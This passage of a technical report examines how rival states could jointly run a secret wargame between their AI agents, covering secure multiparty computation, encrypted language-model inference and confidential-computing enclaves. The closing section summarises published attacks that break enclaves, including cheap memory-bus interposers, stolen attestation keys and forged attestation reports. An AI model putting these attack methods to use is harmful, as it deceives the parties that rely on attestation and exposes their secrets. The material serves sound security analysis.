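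The protocol in Hemenway, Lu and colleagues' *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (2016) runs between the two operators alone, without the third server. It combines secret sharing of bits with garbled circuits and took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The security proof covers semi-honest operators, but the researchers also showed how to add authentication codes to guard against cheating. Scientific American reported that the protocols from DARPA's programme took 90 seconds, compared with milliseconds for the same calculation unprotected. These timings are about a decade old, so they are a poor guide to performance on current hardware.

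The European Space Agency is funding a successor, ShareSat, which Cybernetica is developing from its earlier prototype (Valdma and Veskus 2025, *Decade of Advancement*). The operators learn which satellites are involved, when they will be closest and how likely they are to collide. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, reports that the whole process takes about seven minutes for each close approach. That is longer than the old 90 seconds, but ShareSat also has to search two secret trajectories for the moment when the satellites are closest. At that rate, the 600 daily checks in the RAND report would take 70 hours, so three sets of servers could keep up.

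Varkel's own experiments concern accuracy. An operator's data give a satellite's position only at intervals, in this case once a minute, and the servers have to estimate where it was in between. Varkel removed known positions from real trajectories and had the servers work them out from the neighbouring ones, using a curve through two, four or six points:

| Known positions used | Average error | Time per estimate |
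|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,208 m | 1.7 ms |
| 4 | 22 m | 6.8 ms |
| 6 | 0.03 m | 15.6 ms |

Only the six-point version met the target of an error of at most one metre. It took about nine times as long as the two-point version and was 500,000 times as accurate. The two-point version draws a straight line between known positions, and its error shrinks with the square of the gap between them, so operators using it would need to enter a position about once a second to get within a metre.

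Designers of a war simulation face a similar choice if their model assumes that losses stay constant during each step. Varkel's results suggest that they should use their arithmetic on secret data for a better formula at each step before adding many more steps. This helps most in the smooth parts of a model, such as attrition and movement, and hardly at all where a single event causes an abrupt change.

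ShareSat's timings are for servers that all follow the protocol and never collude. Two rivals can't count on either condition, so they need timings for two parties who may cheat.

### The price of distrust

In *The Final Security Frontier* (2026), Brandon, Stillman and colleagues measured what happens without those assumptions. They used Jetson Nano boards, small computers that can survive the radiation in orbit, each with four 1.47 GHz processor cores. The link between the boards carried 10 megabits per second, about as much as a slow home connection, with a delay of 1.2 milliseconds each way.

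In the two-party task, one satellite flies towards a target while avoiding another satellite. The positions are public because anyone nearby can observe them. The secrets are mainly numbers that describe how precise each satellite's sensors are, from which a competitor could infer the sensors' design. The satellites jointly compute how hard the first one should fire its thrusters. Only that satellite receives the answer, with noise added because the exact answer would reveal too much. The short calculation consists of some multiplications, a comparison, divisions and one exponential, which is the slowest operation.

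Brandon and colleagues tried seven protocols from MP-SPDZ, a free library of MPC software. Five of them show where the time goes:

| Protocol | Adversary | Time | Data sent by one party | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hemi | Semi-honest | 7.38 s | 3.47 MB | 299 |
| semi2k | Semi-honest | 21.7 s | 14.5 MB | 363 |
| semi | Semi-honest | 55.3 s | 31 MB | 1,305 |
| spdz2k | Malicious | 965 s | 694 MB | 1,648 |
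| mascot | Malicious | 1,180 s | 900 MB | 4,106 |

Satellites this close together need an answer within 30 seconds to five minutes. The best semi-honest protocol is easily fast enough, but both maliciously secure protocols take more than 15 minutes.

Rivals fall into the slow case, where the fastest protocol that protects against cheating takes 131 times as long as hemi, the fastest semi-honest one. This ratio somewhat overstates the slowdown caused by the protection itself. The protocol semi is mascot without the protection, and semi2k is spdz2k without it. Mascot takes 21 times as long as semi, and spdz2k takes 44 times as long as semi2k. The rest of the gap exists because hemi prepares its multiplication triples with a limited form of homomorphic encryption, and the researchers did not test a protocol that does the same while protecting against cheating.

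They could not test garbled circuits either, because the software did not support some of the operations in their programs. Authenticated garbling might do much better on this task. The calculation would probably need no more than a million AND gates, which is enough for about 120 multiplications of 64-bit numbers. The best scheme described earlier uses 257 bits per gate, so the tables would take about 32 megabytes, a small fraction of the 694 megabytes that spdz2k sent. This estimate is based on gate counts, and nobody has measured it.

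Rivals who could agree on a neutral third participant would gain far more speed than they would from a better protocol. In the study's other task, three satellites inspect an object and combine their estimates of its position, while each keeps the precision of its sensors secret. If at most one of the three is corrupt, this takes 0.28 seconds when that party is semi-honest and 2.7 seconds when it is malicious. If two may be corrupt and malicious, it takes about 2,800 seconds, roughly a thousand times as long.

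Rivals can do most of the work in advance. Almost all of the 2,800 seconds the satellites' computation took went into preparing triples and other random material. Once this was ready, the satellites needed less than four seconds and sent less than a megabyte each. Brandon and colleagues point out that operators can prepare for a planned inspection, though not schedule an emergency manoeuvre. Two rivals could likewise build up a stock of triples in peacetime.

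### From one calculation to a whole war

To get from these measurements to a war, suppose that each step of the simulation takes as much work as one collision-avoidance calculation. This is a guess. The simple battle used as an example in this report needs less work per step, while a step that moves a thousand units and checks which of them can see each other needs far more. At the measured rates, the totals are:

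| | Semi-honest rivals | Malicious rivals |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 1,000 steps in sequence | 2 hours | 11 days |
| Data each party sends for 10,000 runs | 35 terabytes | 7 petabytes |
| Time to send it at 10 megabits per second | 11 months | 176 years |
| Time to send it at 100 gigabits per second | 46 minutes | 6.4 days |

The semi-honest total is about 50,000 times the 640 megabytes estimated earlier for secret sharing. That estimate left out comparing values and preparing triples, which make up most of the traffic in a realistic protocol.

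Two powerful AI systems would use faster hardware than Jetson boards and a 10-megabit link. Sending the data took about 580 of the 965 seconds for the maliciously secure calculation, and most of the remaining 385 seconds was probably computation. If each rival had 100 servers, each 100 times as fast as a Jetson board, the computing for all 10,000 runs would take about four and a half days. They could send the data in the same week over a link of 100 gigabits per second. The job would be expensive but possible. Even so, *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025) lists joint data analysis by several organisations among the applications that remain rare because they need more performance than current techniques provide.

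Faster equipment does not reduce the delay caused by the distance between the rivals. At 1,648 rounds per step, a run of 1,000 steps has more than 1.6 million rounds. If each message takes 50 milliseconds, the parties spend about 23 hours waiting. Preparation also shortens this wait, because the parties can make the triples for many steps at once. In the three-satellite task, only an eighth of the rounds depended on the inputs. At that proportion, the wait falls to about three hours. Putting the rivals' computers in the same building would cut it to minutes or less.

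### Language models on hidden data

If AI agents submit their own neural networks as their secret plans, the simulation must run those networks without revealing them. Most research on running large networks privately now concerns transformers, the type of network behind language models. In this work, one party usually has a secret question and the other has a secret model.

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems for running transformers privately. In 2022, the largest model run with conventional cryptographic protection had 0.34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The record rose to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024 and has not risen since, while public models have passed a trillion. Fifty-five of the systems assume semi-honest parties, and only four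 protect against malicious ones.

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word, and needs another pass through the network for every token. Das and colleagues collected published times for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters and projected them to a model of 70 billion:

| System | Who computes | Time per token, 7–13 billion | Time per token, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
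| SIGMA | Two parties, helped by a dealer | 23–38 s | 2 minutes |
| PUMA | Three parties | 164 s | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | Two parties | 832 s | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS | One party, on encrypted data | 28 minutes | 4 hours |

Without protection, a 70-billion-parameter model takes tens of milliseconds per token. The four rows are only roughly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and counted different overheads. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems shared enough assumptions for a direct comparison.

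SIGMA looks fastest partly because its reported time excludes preparation. A dealer, a third party that both sides trust, creates single-use keys in advance for the two computing parties to use during the run. One pass uses 255 to 419 gigabytes of keys. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1.4 terabytes, which would take 20 minutes to deliver over a fast local network. *FuseFSS* (2026), a newer system of the same kind with a modern graphics processor for each party, still needs preparation and assumes semi-honest parties. BumbleBee is the closest match for two rivals working without a third party, because it needs no dealer and hides both the input and the model. It sends 5.6 gigabytes per token.

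NEXUS can process 32 questions together, which reduces its time to 52 seconds per token for each question. Such batching would suit a Monte Carlo simulation.

The nonlinear functions between the multiplications by the model's weights add the most overhead. One is softmax, which turns scores into proportions and needs exponentials and a division. Forty of the 62 systems approximate such functions, 14 alter the model to avoid them, and only seven reproduce the original exactly. A chatbot's user may not notice the difference, but in a wargame a small error could change an order and then the rest of the war. The rivals would therefore need to check that the altered agents still make the same decisions as the originals.

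### Graphics processors

The newest results for homomorphic encryption come from graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also train and run most AI models. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents Themis, a system that runs Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on encrypted text. On one H100, a data-centre GPU, Themis processed an encrypted text of 128 tokens in about six minutes, 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method that took 1,652 seconds (about 28 minutes).

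Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for the same model and text length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPUs took 21.6 seconds. The software automatically divides the encrypted computation among the GPUs and schedules data transfers between them. Other engineers have designed custom chips for homomorphic encryption, but anyone can buy ordinary GPUs.

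These results also shorten the expected running time of the simpler simulations. The earlier estimate of 15 hours for a 1,000-step war under homomorphic encryption used timings from Lage et al. You et al. report 18.8 milliseconds per bootstrapping on one H100, so the 600 bootstrappings in that example would take 11 seconds. The multiplications between them add time, and a key shared by two rivals may require larger parameters, but the total should be closer to minutes than to hours. For a numerical simulation with few comparisons, homomorphic encryption on a GPU may now be faster than secret sharing over a long distance.

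Adding GPUs to a single run soon stops helping, because they have to exchange data during each bootstrapping. Eight H100s only reduce the bootstrapping time from 18.8 to 11.5 milliseconds, and You et al. found no gain from extra RTX 4090s, which have slower connections. Rivals with many GPUs would do better to give each GPU its own share of the 10,000 runs.

### A wargame between two language models

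A wargame might last 20 turns, with two agents that each read a short report of what their forces can see and then write orders in exactly 100 tokens every turn. The length has to be fixed because a system can reveal the number of tokens even when it hides the tokens themselves, as Das and colleagues note. One game then requires 4,000 tokens, which a 70-billion-parameter model could write in a few minutes without privacy protection.

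Multiplying the published times by 4,000 gives the following estimates, none of which includes protection against malicious parties:

| System | One game, 7–13 billion parameters | One game, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 26–42 hours | 5 days |
| PUMA | 8 days | 11 weeks |
| BumbleBee | 39 days | 1 year |
| NEXUS, one game at a time | 11 weeks | 22 months |

The system by You and colleagues would bring a game with the 8-billion-parameter model down to 24 hours on eight GPUs, if it ran a complete 21.6-second pass for every token. The actual time could be shorter, because language models normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of computing them again. *Cachemir* (2026) adapts this technique to encrypted data, which should make each new token faster to compute. The time could also be longer, because the 21.6-second pass is for a text of only 128 tokens,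 or about 100 words. An agent that had to take a whole campaign into account would need a much longer text, and every pass would take longer.

With homomorphic encryption, the agents' owners could leave their networks unencrypted. The report for A's agent would be encrypted under the joint key. A would run its network on the encrypted report, using its own machines, and the network would output encrypted orders that A could not read. B would do the same for its agent.

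The timings leave out two parts of the work, the first of which is choosing each token. In ordinary private inference, the user decrypts the model's output and picks the next token from it. In the wargame nobody may see the orders, so the rivals have to pick each token inside the secure computation. The 8-billion-parameter model chooses among about 128,000 tokens. A garbled circuit that finds the one with the highest 16-bit score needs roughly 6 million AND gates, or 150 megabytes per token with the smallest tables described earlier. The total is 600 gigabytes per game, which is manageable on a fast link.

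Private simulation also makes cheating harder to detect. B cannot repeat A's computation without A's weights, so the rivals can no longer catch a dishonest evaluator by comparing results. A would instead have to prove that its orders came from a proper run of the network, and proving this for such a large computation would add a heavy burden.

Brandon and colleagues' measurements give a rough idea of how much malicious security might slow a simulation under MPC. If it slowed BumbleBee by the same factor of 21 to 44, one game would take two to five years. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because a satellite calculation is very different from a language model. Even a tenth of that time would be too long for two sides on the brink of war.

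One game is also too few to estimate the odds well. An estimate accurate to about 5 percentage points needs a hundred games. At 24 hours per game, those would occupy a hundred eight-GPU machines for a day, which a large AI developer could afford. Ten thousand games would take almost 2 million GPU-hours. So semi-honest rivals could already play a rough version of this wargame with small models, but it would take too long to be useful if the rivals were malicious or their agents were as large as today's leading models.

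The two sides could instead use much smaller networks. BERT-Base, an older language model with 110 million parameters, takes 4.94 seconds per pass on eight H100s in You and colleagues' tests. A network of that size could choose from a list of possible moves instead of writing out orders, so the two sides would need only 40 passes per game. Each game would take a little over three minutes, and a hundred machines could play 10,000 games in under six hours. Each rival could train its small network to imitate the decisions of its full-sized agent. The verdict would then apply to a war between the imitations, and it would mislead both sides if one imitation was much better than the other.

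## Secure enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave runs the simulation on decrypted data at close to normal speed, so the rivals could play the wargame with their full-sized agents instead of small imitations. But each rival has to trust the chipmakers and whoever controls the building that houses the machine.

### How the hardware shields a running program

A cloud server runs many virtual machines, each with its own operating system, under a control program called the hypervisor. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read and change everything inside the virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine even from a hostile hypervisor.

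In AMD's version, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a small security processor on the chip creates a random key for each virtual machine. It passes the key directly to the circuits that connect the chip to main memory. These circuits encrypt everything that leaves the chip and decrypt it when it returns, so the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. The chip also encrypts the virtual machine's registers, which hold the numbers it is working on, whenever the hypervisor takes over.

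Encryption alone does not stop the hypervisor from swapping encrypted blocks of memory or putting back old ones. In a war simulation, restoring an old block might bring back units that had already been destroyed. The chip therefore keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each block and where the block belongs, and checks the table when a program uses the memory. If the hypervisor has tampered with a block, the virtual machine gets an error instead of false data.

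### Checking what is running

Hidden memory does not help B if A has loaded a program that sends A all of B's plans. Attestation lets B check the program before sending anything.

As the virtual machine starts, the security processor calculates a fingerprint of its initial memory, called the launch measurement. It works through the memory one page at a time. For page i it calculates

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, H(page i), address, type, permissions),

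where H is a hash function and Mᵢ₋₁ is the result for the previous page. If anyone changes a single byte or loads the pages in a different order, the final measurement changes.

The security processor puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key that only this chip has. It derives the key from the chip's firmware version and secrets that AMD fuses into the chip during manufacture. AMD's root key certifies a key for each processor family, and the family key certifies the chip's key. B can check these signatures in order, starting from its own copy of AMD's public root key.

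A valid report shows which program started, but not that the program is safe. If the simulator mishandles malformed war plans, a rival could exploit that flaw to take over the virtual machine after both sides have approved it. The measurement also leaves out anything the machine loads after starting. The rivals should therefore put the whole simulator in the initial memory, or have the measured software check the hash of every file it loads later.

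### Intel, AMD and NVIDIA

Intel and AMD protect virtual machines differently, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026). Intel's TDX relies on privileged firmware, the TDX Module, to manage the protected virtual machine and its memory, while AMD uses its security processor and checks built into the hardware. An AMD chip signs its own attestation reports, but the paper describes TDX attestation as dependent on Intel's online service. In a crisis, rivals would probably prefer a system they can verify offline, with certificates downloaded beforehand.

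Intel also has an older system, SGX, which protects a single program instead of a virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX much easier to use, but TDX requires users to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine. With SGX, the rivals would have less code to inspect.

Large AI agents also need GPUs. *C8s* (2026) explains that a confidential GPU must work with a confidential processor, which anchors the attestation. The GPU produces its own attestation report confirming that its protection is on, and the rivals would check this report alongside the processor's. They then have to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD.

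NVIDIA's H100 encrypts its traffic with the processor, but Chrapek and colleagues point out that it does not encrypt its own memory or its links to other GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation protects both, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Protected links matter for any agent too large for one GPU, because its secret weights and orders would cross them.

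### One session from start to finish

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published design for a private simulation session between two rivals. The design lets organisations that distrust one another combine their data and programs in one virtual machine.

1. A and B agree on the simulator's source code and inspect it. They also write a manifest that lists the programs and data each side will supply, which program may read which data, and who receives which output.
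2. Each rival compiles the code on its own machines and calculates the expected launch measurement. They must get exactly the same bytes, so they have to fix the compiler version and every software library, and remove timestamps.
3. The host starts the virtual machine and loads the manifest. The software inside then refuses any change to the manifest until someone restarts the machine.
4. The software creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. Each rival sends it a random number and receives a signed report that contains the launch measurement and hashes of the public key and that number. The number proves that the report is new. The software also signs the manifest with its private key.
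5. Each rival checks the signatures, the measurement, the manifest and the firmware version. It also checks that nobody has switched on debugging. If everything is correct, it encrypts its private input with the public key and sends it.
6. The virtual machine runs the simulation and sends each rival the verdict.
7. The virtual machine shuts down. Its files existed only in memory, so they disappear. The private key disappears too, so a host that recorded the encrypted inputs cannot read them later or use them in a second run.

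Thijsman and colleagues built a prototype on AMD hardware. It does not yet encrypt the connections or check who is sending data, so real rivals would have to add both. Producing an attestation report took about 4.4 milliseconds.

Each side's program runs in its own sandbox, an isolated area where it can access only the data and outputs listed in the manifest. The rivals could then submit their agents as ordinary programs, and neither agent could read the other's memory. But the sandbox does not control what a program sends through a permitted output. The plan described earlier surrenders if B's weak point is in the north. If the simulator gave that plan the weak point's location, the sandbox would not stop the plan from leaking it by surrendering.

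Running code this way takes little money or expertise. Li (2025), in *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia*, asked high school students with no experience of enclaves to rerun the calculations from published papers on TDX cloud machines. Most succeeded, at an average of $1.35 to $1.80 per paper. But each calculation had only one party, and nobody had a reason to attack the machine.

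### How much speed the protection takes

In the tests below, the protection reduced program speed by between less than 1 percent and about a quarter, although unpatched GPU software can lose more than a third of its speed. The table includes tests of an H100 from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026).

| Hardware | Task | Overhead | Source |
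|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 0.8% | Thijsman and colleagues |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Database held in memory | 3% | Thijsman and colleagues |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Small image-recognition network | 16–20% | Thijsman and colleagues |
| Intel TDX, one processor | Llama 2 language model | 6–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Intel TDX, two processors | Llama 2 language model | 12–24% | Chrapek and colleagues |
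| One NVIDIA H100 | Language models | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| One NVIDIA H100 | Models with 7 and 30 billion parameters | 15–17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Four or eight NVIDIA B200s | Model with 229 billion parameters | 1.5–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues give their results as 18 and 21 percent because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed, rather than by the speed without protection as in the table.

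The AMD figures cover only the hardware protection. The sandbox in Thijsman and colleagues' prototype added about 5 percent to the running time of the matrix calculation, but roughly halved the speed of database lookups. A war simulation that constantly looks up terrain and units would have a slowdown closer to that of the database.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, found that encryption slows communication with a GPU but not the GPU's own calculations. Sending the GPU one task takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.5. In one test, a language model needed about 185 such tasks for each round of tokens, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5.

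Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the whole sequence of tasks and sending it in one batch. In a synthetic test, this cut the time per round from 2.4 times the unprotected time to 1.04 times. Standard software lost 34 to 39 percent of its speed on a single B200, while a patched version in a similar test usually lost about 1 percent or less. When a model runs on several GPUs, the encrypted links between them still cause some delay, which made training on eight GPUs 10 to 13 percent slower.

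In Asad and Grunseid's test, a 229-billion-parameter model produced 5,717 tokens per second on eight protected B200s, with 128 requests running at once. At that rate, 10,000 wargames between language models, at 4,000 tokens each, would take just under two hours, about six minutes longer than without protection. That is about 16 GPU-hours, whereas the same number of games under homomorphic encryption needed almost 2 million GPU-hours with a model of only 8 billion parameters.

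The real time would be somewhat longer, because shorter replies raise the overhead. It rose to 14 percent when the benchmark's replies were 256 tokens long instead of 2,048, and the agents' orders have only 100. The benchmark also did not hide patterns of memory use and traffic. Those patterns depend on the secret text, because the model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks. A cautious rival would probably choose a model that uses all its weights for every token, which would be slower.

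### Whom the rivals still have to trust

Asad and colleagues set out what users of AMD's system take on trust, and much the same list applies to Intel and NVIDIA:

- The chip maker must not have built a back door into the chip.
- It must also keep its signing keys secret and run an honest key service. Anyone with the root key could certify a false chip key, sign a report for a machine with no protection at all, and read whatever the rivals sent to it.
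- The firmware that manages the keys and signs the reports must have no exploitable flaws.
- Whoever has physical custody of the running machine must not attack the hardware.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American companies. A rival of the United States would have to believe that the US government had not forced any of them to help it. The United States would have less reason to worry about this, so the same machine could offer the two sides very different levels of security.

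Physical custody of the machine is a smaller problem in an ordinary cloud. The cloud company owns the building, but it sells confidentiality to thousands of customers and would lose business if caught stealing data. AMD's design assumes that the company may misuse its software but will not tamper with the running chip. Such tampering takes special equipment, and researchers have shown that it works on current chips. A rival with custody of the machine has a strong motive to try it and can practise for months on identical machines.

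If the inputs include the agents themselves, a successful attack would give the thief the other side's complete AI system, a greater loss than a war plan. The rivals might therefore still prefer small imitations of their agents, even though an enclave can run the full versions.

### Who should hold the machine

If A hosts the machine, A's secrets never leave its building, but B's secrets are on hardware that its enemy controls. Thijsman and colleagues allow a participant to act as host, but they leave protection against physical attacks to the underlying hardware. AMD in turn leaves that protection to the host, which here is A, so only the difficulty of a physical attack would protect B's secrets.

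If each side hosts a machine and they compare the results, neither can falsify the verdict by tampering with its own machine. But both machines receive both sets of secrets, so A's secrets are now exposed as well. The comparison would not reveal a theft, because a machine can leak its data and still give the right answer. The two machines also have to produce identical results from the same random numbers. The sandbox in 2cVM helps by fixing exactly how programs round fractions, but large models on GPUs often give slightly different results between runs.

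The rivals could protect their secrets better by splitting them between the two machines and running an MPC protocol between the enclaves. If A then read the memory of its own machine, it would see only random-looking shares. As long as both enclaves worked, they would also force the rivals to follow the protocol, so a fast semi-honest protocol might be enough. But if A could also alter the program in its enclave, that protocol would no longer guarantee privacy. A protocol designed to withstand malicious parties would, but it would be much slower.

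A guarded neutral site seems the best of these options for secrecy. The guards would never see the secrets and would only have to keep people away from the machine. The site also seems safer than a three-way MPC protocol that includes a neutral party, because a corrupt neutral party could give its shares to A, while a corrupt guard would still have to help A break into the chip.

The guards would have to start work before the session, since someone could alter the machine or extract its signing key in advance. The rivals could pick a machine at random from a large stock, record its chip's identifier, and accept only reports from that chip. AMD lets cloud providers use a different signing key that hides the identifier, so the rivals would have to forbid its use. After the session, they could destroy the machine. A rival with no representative at the site would also need proof that the chip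 was there.

### Agents that inspect a secret and then forget it

An enclave can also host a negotiation. DiGiovanni and Clifton's secure box and Schlegel and Sun's forgetful buyer, both described earlier, depend on something like this. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) works out the economics of such a negotiation between an inventor and an investor. The name combines NDA (non-disclosure agreement) with AI.

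In one model, an invention is worth ω with an investor's help and a fraction α of that without it. Without an enclave, the investor could take the invention once it was disclosed (Arrow's paradox), so the inventor reveals nothing and earns αω. With an enclave, each side sends in an AI agent. The inventor's agent reveals everything, and the two agents bargain over a price. If they agree, the enclave releases the invention and the payment. If either agent refuses, the enclave deletes the session.

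The agents split the gain from cooperating equally, so the inventor receives (1 + α)ω/2. If the invention is worth $10 million with the investor's help and $4 million without it, the inventor gets $7 million and the investor gets $3 million. Limits on what each agent may accept keep the arrangement worthwhile even if the agents make fairly large mistakes. Two rivals could use the same arrangement to let their agents study both war plans and negotiate a settlement. Only the settlement would leave the enclave.

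Stephenson and colleagues prefer full inspection to cryptographic proofs of selected facts, because the party receiving the proofs may not know what to ask. In their example, a buyer sees proof that an item can lift 10,000 pounds on little fuel, assumes it is a forklift, and receives an elephant. A rival could make the same mistake if it saw proof of how many tanks the other side had but did not think to ask whether the tanks had fuel.

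The paper also asks how valuable a secret can be if the enclave may leak. Suppose the parties split the secret among enclaves from several providers, and any k of them can recover it by colluding. Others detect the collusion with probability P, in which case each provider pays a penalty C and gains nothing. Otherwise the k providers share ω. Collusion does not pay if

(1 − P)ω/k ≤ PC, or ω ≤ kPC/(1 − P).

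Stephenson and colleagues consider five providers, any three of which can recover the secret. They assume a 0.5 percent chance of detecting one provider acting alone and a 4.4 percent chance of detecting three acting together. They estimate that each provider caught would lose $7.5 billion, the value of its whole confidential-computing business. Under these assumptions, which they call somewhat ad hoc, the arrangement can protect a secret worth about $1 billion. A leading AI system or a country's war plan could easily be worth more.

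The model is much less reassuring when a rival hosts the only machine. In the earlier example of two countries, country 1 gains 0.1 from knowing country 2's weak point, and the disputed territory is worth 1. With k = 1 and a 0.5 percent chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter theft would be 19.9, almost 20 times the value of the territory. If guards raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, a penalty of 0.1 would be enough, or 0.2 if country 1 could still use the secret after being caught. Guards therefore help even if they cannot stop every attack, as long as they are likely to notice one.

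For secrets above the limit, Stephenson and colleagues suggest revealing only a part that the enclave can safely protect. Rivals could do this too, but the verdict would be less accurate if they left out their most important secrets.

AI agents may not take advantage of an enclave even when it is secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested ten language models in the role of the inventor's agent. Another model scored how much they revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The average score was 0.30 when the models were told there was no enclave and 0.45 when they were told there was one. A successful attestation check raised the average only slightly, to 0.47, while a failed check reduced it to 0.09.

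The average for successful checks combines very different results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed more than twice as much after a successful check, while GPT-4o revealed 71 percent less. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, language models that could negotiate in such an enclave formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that negotiated normally. Bottazzi and Park suspect the models did not recognise that they were in a protected environment.

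The inventor experiment used neither a real enclave nor real attestations, and newer models may respond differently. In the session described above, each rival also checks the attestation before sending its agent, so the agent does not have to judge the evidence itself. But a rival that wants its agent to negotiate openly would still have to train or instruct it to do so. The rival would also have to test this beforehand, because the enclave deletes the conversation.

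## How secure enclaves have been broken

Since 2025, researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's server enclaves with home-made devices that cost less than a laptop, and sometimes with software alone. Most of these attacks are a tolerable risk for a company that trusts its cloud provider, but not for B if A hosts the simulation, because A can open the machine at any time and would gain from reading B's war plan.

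### Attacks on the memory bus

Data travel between the processor and the memory along wires called the memory bus. An attacker can tap the bus with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an eavesdropper could follow which memory locations a program was using, because the enclave encrypted its data but not the memory addresses.

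In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for such attacks from second-hand parts for under $1,000, using tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier estimates put the equipment at about $170,000, which made the attacks look feasible only for well-funded laboratories. The attacker must also control the machine's operating system, which the machine's owner can do. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts the time needed at three minutes.

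Four attacks of this kind have appeared since 2025. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Targets | Cost of the device | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, within 45 minutes |
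| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Described as low | Power to make a virtual machine read old data, and forged TDX attestations |

Researchers at KU Leuven built the Battering RAM device with colleagues in Birmingham. The university says the attack leaves no trace, and that an attacker could reach the machine through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance programmes.

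The three attacks from 2025 all exploit deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer can't decrypt a block of memory but can see when an earlier value returns. Suppose a simulator recorded the winner of each of its 10,000 runs in the same otherwise empty block, and every record reached the memory. The observer would see only two different ciphertexts and could count how often each appeared.

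Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but they protected only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped that defence from the server versions so they could protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption in existing chips, and they expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

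*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) attacks server enclaves, which encrypt their memory but do not check that it is current. The DDRop interposer makes the memory discard chosen writes, so the processor reads the old contents as if they were new. AMD's table of memory ownership stops a hypervisor from restoring old data in software, but it does not stop the interposer, which acts outside the chip. The interposer runs at full speed and an attacker can install it in minutes, whereas earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

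### Stealing a session or stealing the key

An attacker who reads an enclave's memory gets the secrets of the programs running on that machine at that time. If A stole B's war plan this way, a new plan on another machine would still be safe.

A stolen attestation key does more damage. A can extract the key from its own machine months before any session. When B later asks for an attestation, A runs an ordinary, unprotected program and signs a report that identifies the program as the agreed simulator running in a genuine enclave. The signatures, launch measurement and firmware version all look right, so B encrypts its private input and sends it to A, who has the private key needed to decrypt it.

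A can also make up the verdict. In the running example, A could report that it wins, and B could not tell whether this was true, because B never sees A's strength score.

Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own, so they could run a language model unprotected and still pass every check. A rival deceived in this way would hand its whole AI agent to the attacker.

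A stolen attestation key cannot decrypt past sessions, because it only signs reports. Future sessions remain at risk until the chip's maker learns of the theft and revokes the chip's certificate.

Reusing keys can spread the damage from one broken enclave to others. Chuang and colleagues broke into one enclave of Secret, a blockchain network, and extracted a key that gave them the master key shared by all the network's enclaves. This exposed the whole network, so rivals should create fresh keys for every simulation.

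AMD's design resists this kind of theft better in one respect. Its attestation key stays with the security processor inside the chip, while Intel's passes through main memory, where a bus attack can reach it (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). However, attackers have reached AMD's key by other routes.

### Attacks that need only software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Milan was the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but no soldering or device on the bus. A server's owner can replace the firmware through the machine's remote management system.

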